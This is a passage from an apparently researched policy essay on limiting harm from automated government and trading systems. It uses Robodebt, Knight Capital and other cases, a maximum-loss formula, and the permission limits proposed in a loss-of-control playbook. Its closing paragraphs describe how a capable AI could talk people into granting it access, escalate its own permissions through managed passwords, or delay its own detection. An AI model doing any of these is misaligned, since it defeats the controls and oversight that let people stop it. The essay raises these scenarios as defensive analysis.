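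Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions and a body that could monitor and audit them. It wanted agencies to explain their systems in plain language and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An accountant who saw that Robodebt divided a year's income by 26 could have identified the problem in minutes. The government began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

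Some of the commission's other proposals would regulate officials more than software. One would require officials to attach any legal advice about the need for new legislation to the proposal they send to ministers, so the 2014 warning about averaging would have reached Cabinet. Another would stop the agency from collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection. A mistaken debt would then be much easier to reverse, because the person would still have the money.

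### Limiting what a system can reach and do

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose limits for a different danger, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system that is doing severe damage. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They would prefer to base safeguards on capabilities, but researchers don't agree on which capabilities a system would need to cause such an event, how these might combine, or at what level the danger begins. The playbook therefore focuses on the conditions in which people use the system.

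The deployment context is the task a system does and where it does it. An AI that transcribes old army records is much less dangerous than one that helps select targets, though both uses are military. Affordances are the resources a system can use, such as an email account or the internet. Permissions determine what it may do with them. For example, an AI with access to a social media site may be allowed to read posts but not publish them. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires, and reviewing them regularly and whenever the risk changes.

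A benefit office that uses an AI agent to read mail and correct records could let the agent change addresses on its own but only draft changes to recorded incomes, which an official would have to approve. The agent would be just as capable under this rule, but a misread letter could no longer create a debt unless an official approved the change.

These limits also help against error. Stix and colleagues point out that even an AI with the right goals could malfunction. Their examples of high-stakes settings are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research, so a government would have to extend the list to cover benefit offices.

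However, giving each system only the permissions its task required would not have been enough in Robodebt or at Knight. Robodebt's program needed to issue debts, and Knight's router needed to send orders. The damage came from how many times each used a permission that looked reasonable for a single case.

### The largest loss before a stop

A rule could take volume into account by asking how much an institution could lose before it noticed a fault and stopped the system:

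M = ℓ × T − R

M is the largest loss, ℓ is the loss per week (or per minute, for a trading firm), T is the time it takes to detect the fault and halt the system, and R is the part of the loss that the institution can recover or compensate for. If M is above a set amount, the system needs extra safeguards before it starts. This formula uses the worst plausible error rate, so it is better suited to shared errors than the formula for average harm.

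Rules triggered by authority, volume and reversibility also avoid the need to estimate how likely a fault is. Jackson and colleagues note that methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries work where engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, which is difficult for a general-purpose AI. A program that performs one calculation has far fewer ways to fail, and a benefit office already knows its caseload and how long its appeals take.

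A hypothetical agency runs a program that issues 10,000 debts a week. In the worst plausible case, a faulty rule makes 40% of them wrong. Each wrong debt takes $1,500 from someone and causes another $500 of damage that a refund doesn't undo, such as interest on a loan. The loss rate is 10,000 × 0.4 × $2,000, or $8 million a week. The agency needs 20 weeks to recognize the fault from complaints and six more to stop the program, by which time the loss has reached $208 million. It later refunds 90% of the money it took, about $140 million, which leaves M at about $68 million.

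The table shows how this changes if the agency limits the program or checks its decisions.

| Arrangement | Weeks until the stop | Wrong debts | Loss before refunds | Largest loss (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 26 | 104,000 | $208 million | $67.6 million |
| Cap of 1,000 debts a week | 26 | 10,400 | $20.8 million | $6.8 million |
| Same cap, but fewer complaints delay detection | 206 | 82,400 | $164.8 million | $53.6 million |
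| No cap, but a weekly random check | 3 | 12,000 | $24 million | $7.8 million |
| Staged start at 500 debts a week, checked after four weeks | 4 | 800 | $1.6 million | $0.5 million |

A cap seems to reduce the loss by 90% only if the agency notices the fault as quickly as it would without the cap. If the agency needs a certain number of complaints before it investigates, a program capped at a tenth of the speed takes ten times as long to produce them. Detection then takes 200 weeks, and the cap prevents only about a fifth of the loss.

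In the random check, independent staff re-decide 50 cases a week from the original evidence. With 40% of debts wrong, they are almost certain to find the fault in the first week, and the table adds two weeks for stopping the program. If the legal limit for M were $10 million, the agency could issue about 1,480 debts a week when relying on complaints over 26 weeks, or about 12,800 with the weekly check. Such a rule would therefore reward an agency for finding its mistakes sooner.

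A staged start is a good way to catch a fault that is present from the beginning. It doesn't help with a fault introduced later, unless each important change sends the program back to the first stage. The early stages also have to use the new function. Knight installed its code on a few servers at a time, but the orders that set off the failure didn't arrive until the installation was over, so the gradual rollout didn't expose the fault.

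The recovery term can make the loss look far too small. Applied only to the money that Robodebt collected and refunded, the formula gives a loss of A$28 million. The loss rate also has to include illness, lost jobs and years without the money, and a refund should count in full only if it arrives in time to help. Deaths need a separate limit because no refund reverses them. If one action can do all the damage, as with the release of an engineered virus, stopping quickly doesn't help, and the only safe course is to prevent the action.

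### The rules applied to the four cases

The next table shows whether each kind of rule would have covered the main cause of the damage if today's rules had existed at the time.

| Rule | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Flash crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | No | No | No | No |
| Compute trigger | No | No | No | No |
| EU high-risk use | Probably not, because the formula isn't AI | The risk model, but not the penalty rule | No | No |
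| GDPR limit on automated decisions | Yes, unless a law authorized the decisions | Mostly no, because officials decided | No | No |
| Market control | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes, through pauses and price bands | Yes, but Knight broke the rule |
| Permission limit | Yes, through a cap or approval of each debt | Hardly, because officials decided | Yes, through a minimum price | Yes, through a position limit |
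| Maximum-loss trigger | Yes | Only if it covers decisions by officials | Partly, because much of the loss fell on others | Yes |

Capability thresholds and compute triggers miss all four cases because companies and lawmakers wrote them for catastrophes.

Nearly every rule that applies to software would fail in the Dutch case, because the all-or-nothing penalty caused most of the harm. A maximum-loss trigger could have covered the case if it had applied to the entire decision process, since the agency could have calculated in advance what a family would owe after a €240 shortfall.

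The flash crash is difficult for another reason. The fund company could have estimated what its own program might lose by selling too cheaply, but it could not see how other firms' programs would react. Only an exchange or a regulator could set a limit for the whole market.

Permission limits do well in the table partly because one can choose a suitable limit in hindsight. In 2016 the Australian government expected large savings that a low weekly cap would have made impossible, so an outside body would probably have had to impose the cap. Even then, officials willing to mislead the Ombudsman could also have given that body a false error rate.

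### What the rules would cost

The most obvious drawback is slower service. If 10,000 cases a week arrive at the hypothetical agency and the program may decide only 1,480, staff have to decide the other 8,520 or leave people waiting. A wait does little harm to someone who might owe a debt, but it can be serious for someone who needs money for rent. That is a reason for stricter limits on programs that take money away than on programs that pay it out, although quick payments can also do harm. Dutch parents got into trouble over advances that the office had paid quickly and later reclaimed. The European Commission treats granting benefits as high-risk too, partly because a mistaken payment can turn into a debt.

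Careful human review is expensive. At 15 minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 decisions a week takes 2,500 hours, or about 67 full-time staff. At one minute a case, four or five people can do it. Both arrangements satisfy a law that only requires human involvement, so the agency has a reason to choose the cheaper one. Impact assessments can also become a formality, particularly if the department that wants the system completes them. Random checks need fewer people and produce an error rate that an auditor can verify.

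Unclear boundaries add legal costs and encourage agencies to redesign a system just enough to escape the rules. The Commission's draft exempts a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age, provided the handler reviews the information, but a chatbot that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk. If a benefit is open to everyone over 67, the applicant's age may settle the case, so the two chatbots differ mostly in how the question is worded. The entry on benefits also excludes tax remission, though remission may be worth as much to a family as a benefit. A maximum-loss trigger would also cause disputes, mainly over what counts as the worst plausible error rate.

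None of these rules offers much protection against a highly capable system that obtains permissions nobody meant to give it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that a future system might persuade people to grant it more access, or get around the limits in unforeseen ways. They also expect institutions to widen permissions voluntarily, because a tightly restricted AI is less useful. Some permissions also let an AI gain others. For example, an AI that can manage passwords for a cloud service could use them to give itself more authority.

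The maximum-loss formula is also weaker against such a system because it assumes that the fault doesn't affect T, and a capable system with a bad goal could delay its own detection. An institution can make this harder by enforcing the cap in separate software that the AI can't change and keeping the original evidence where the AI can't reach it. Whether those barriers would hold depends on what the system can do, so the institution would still need the developer's capability tests to judge whether they would.
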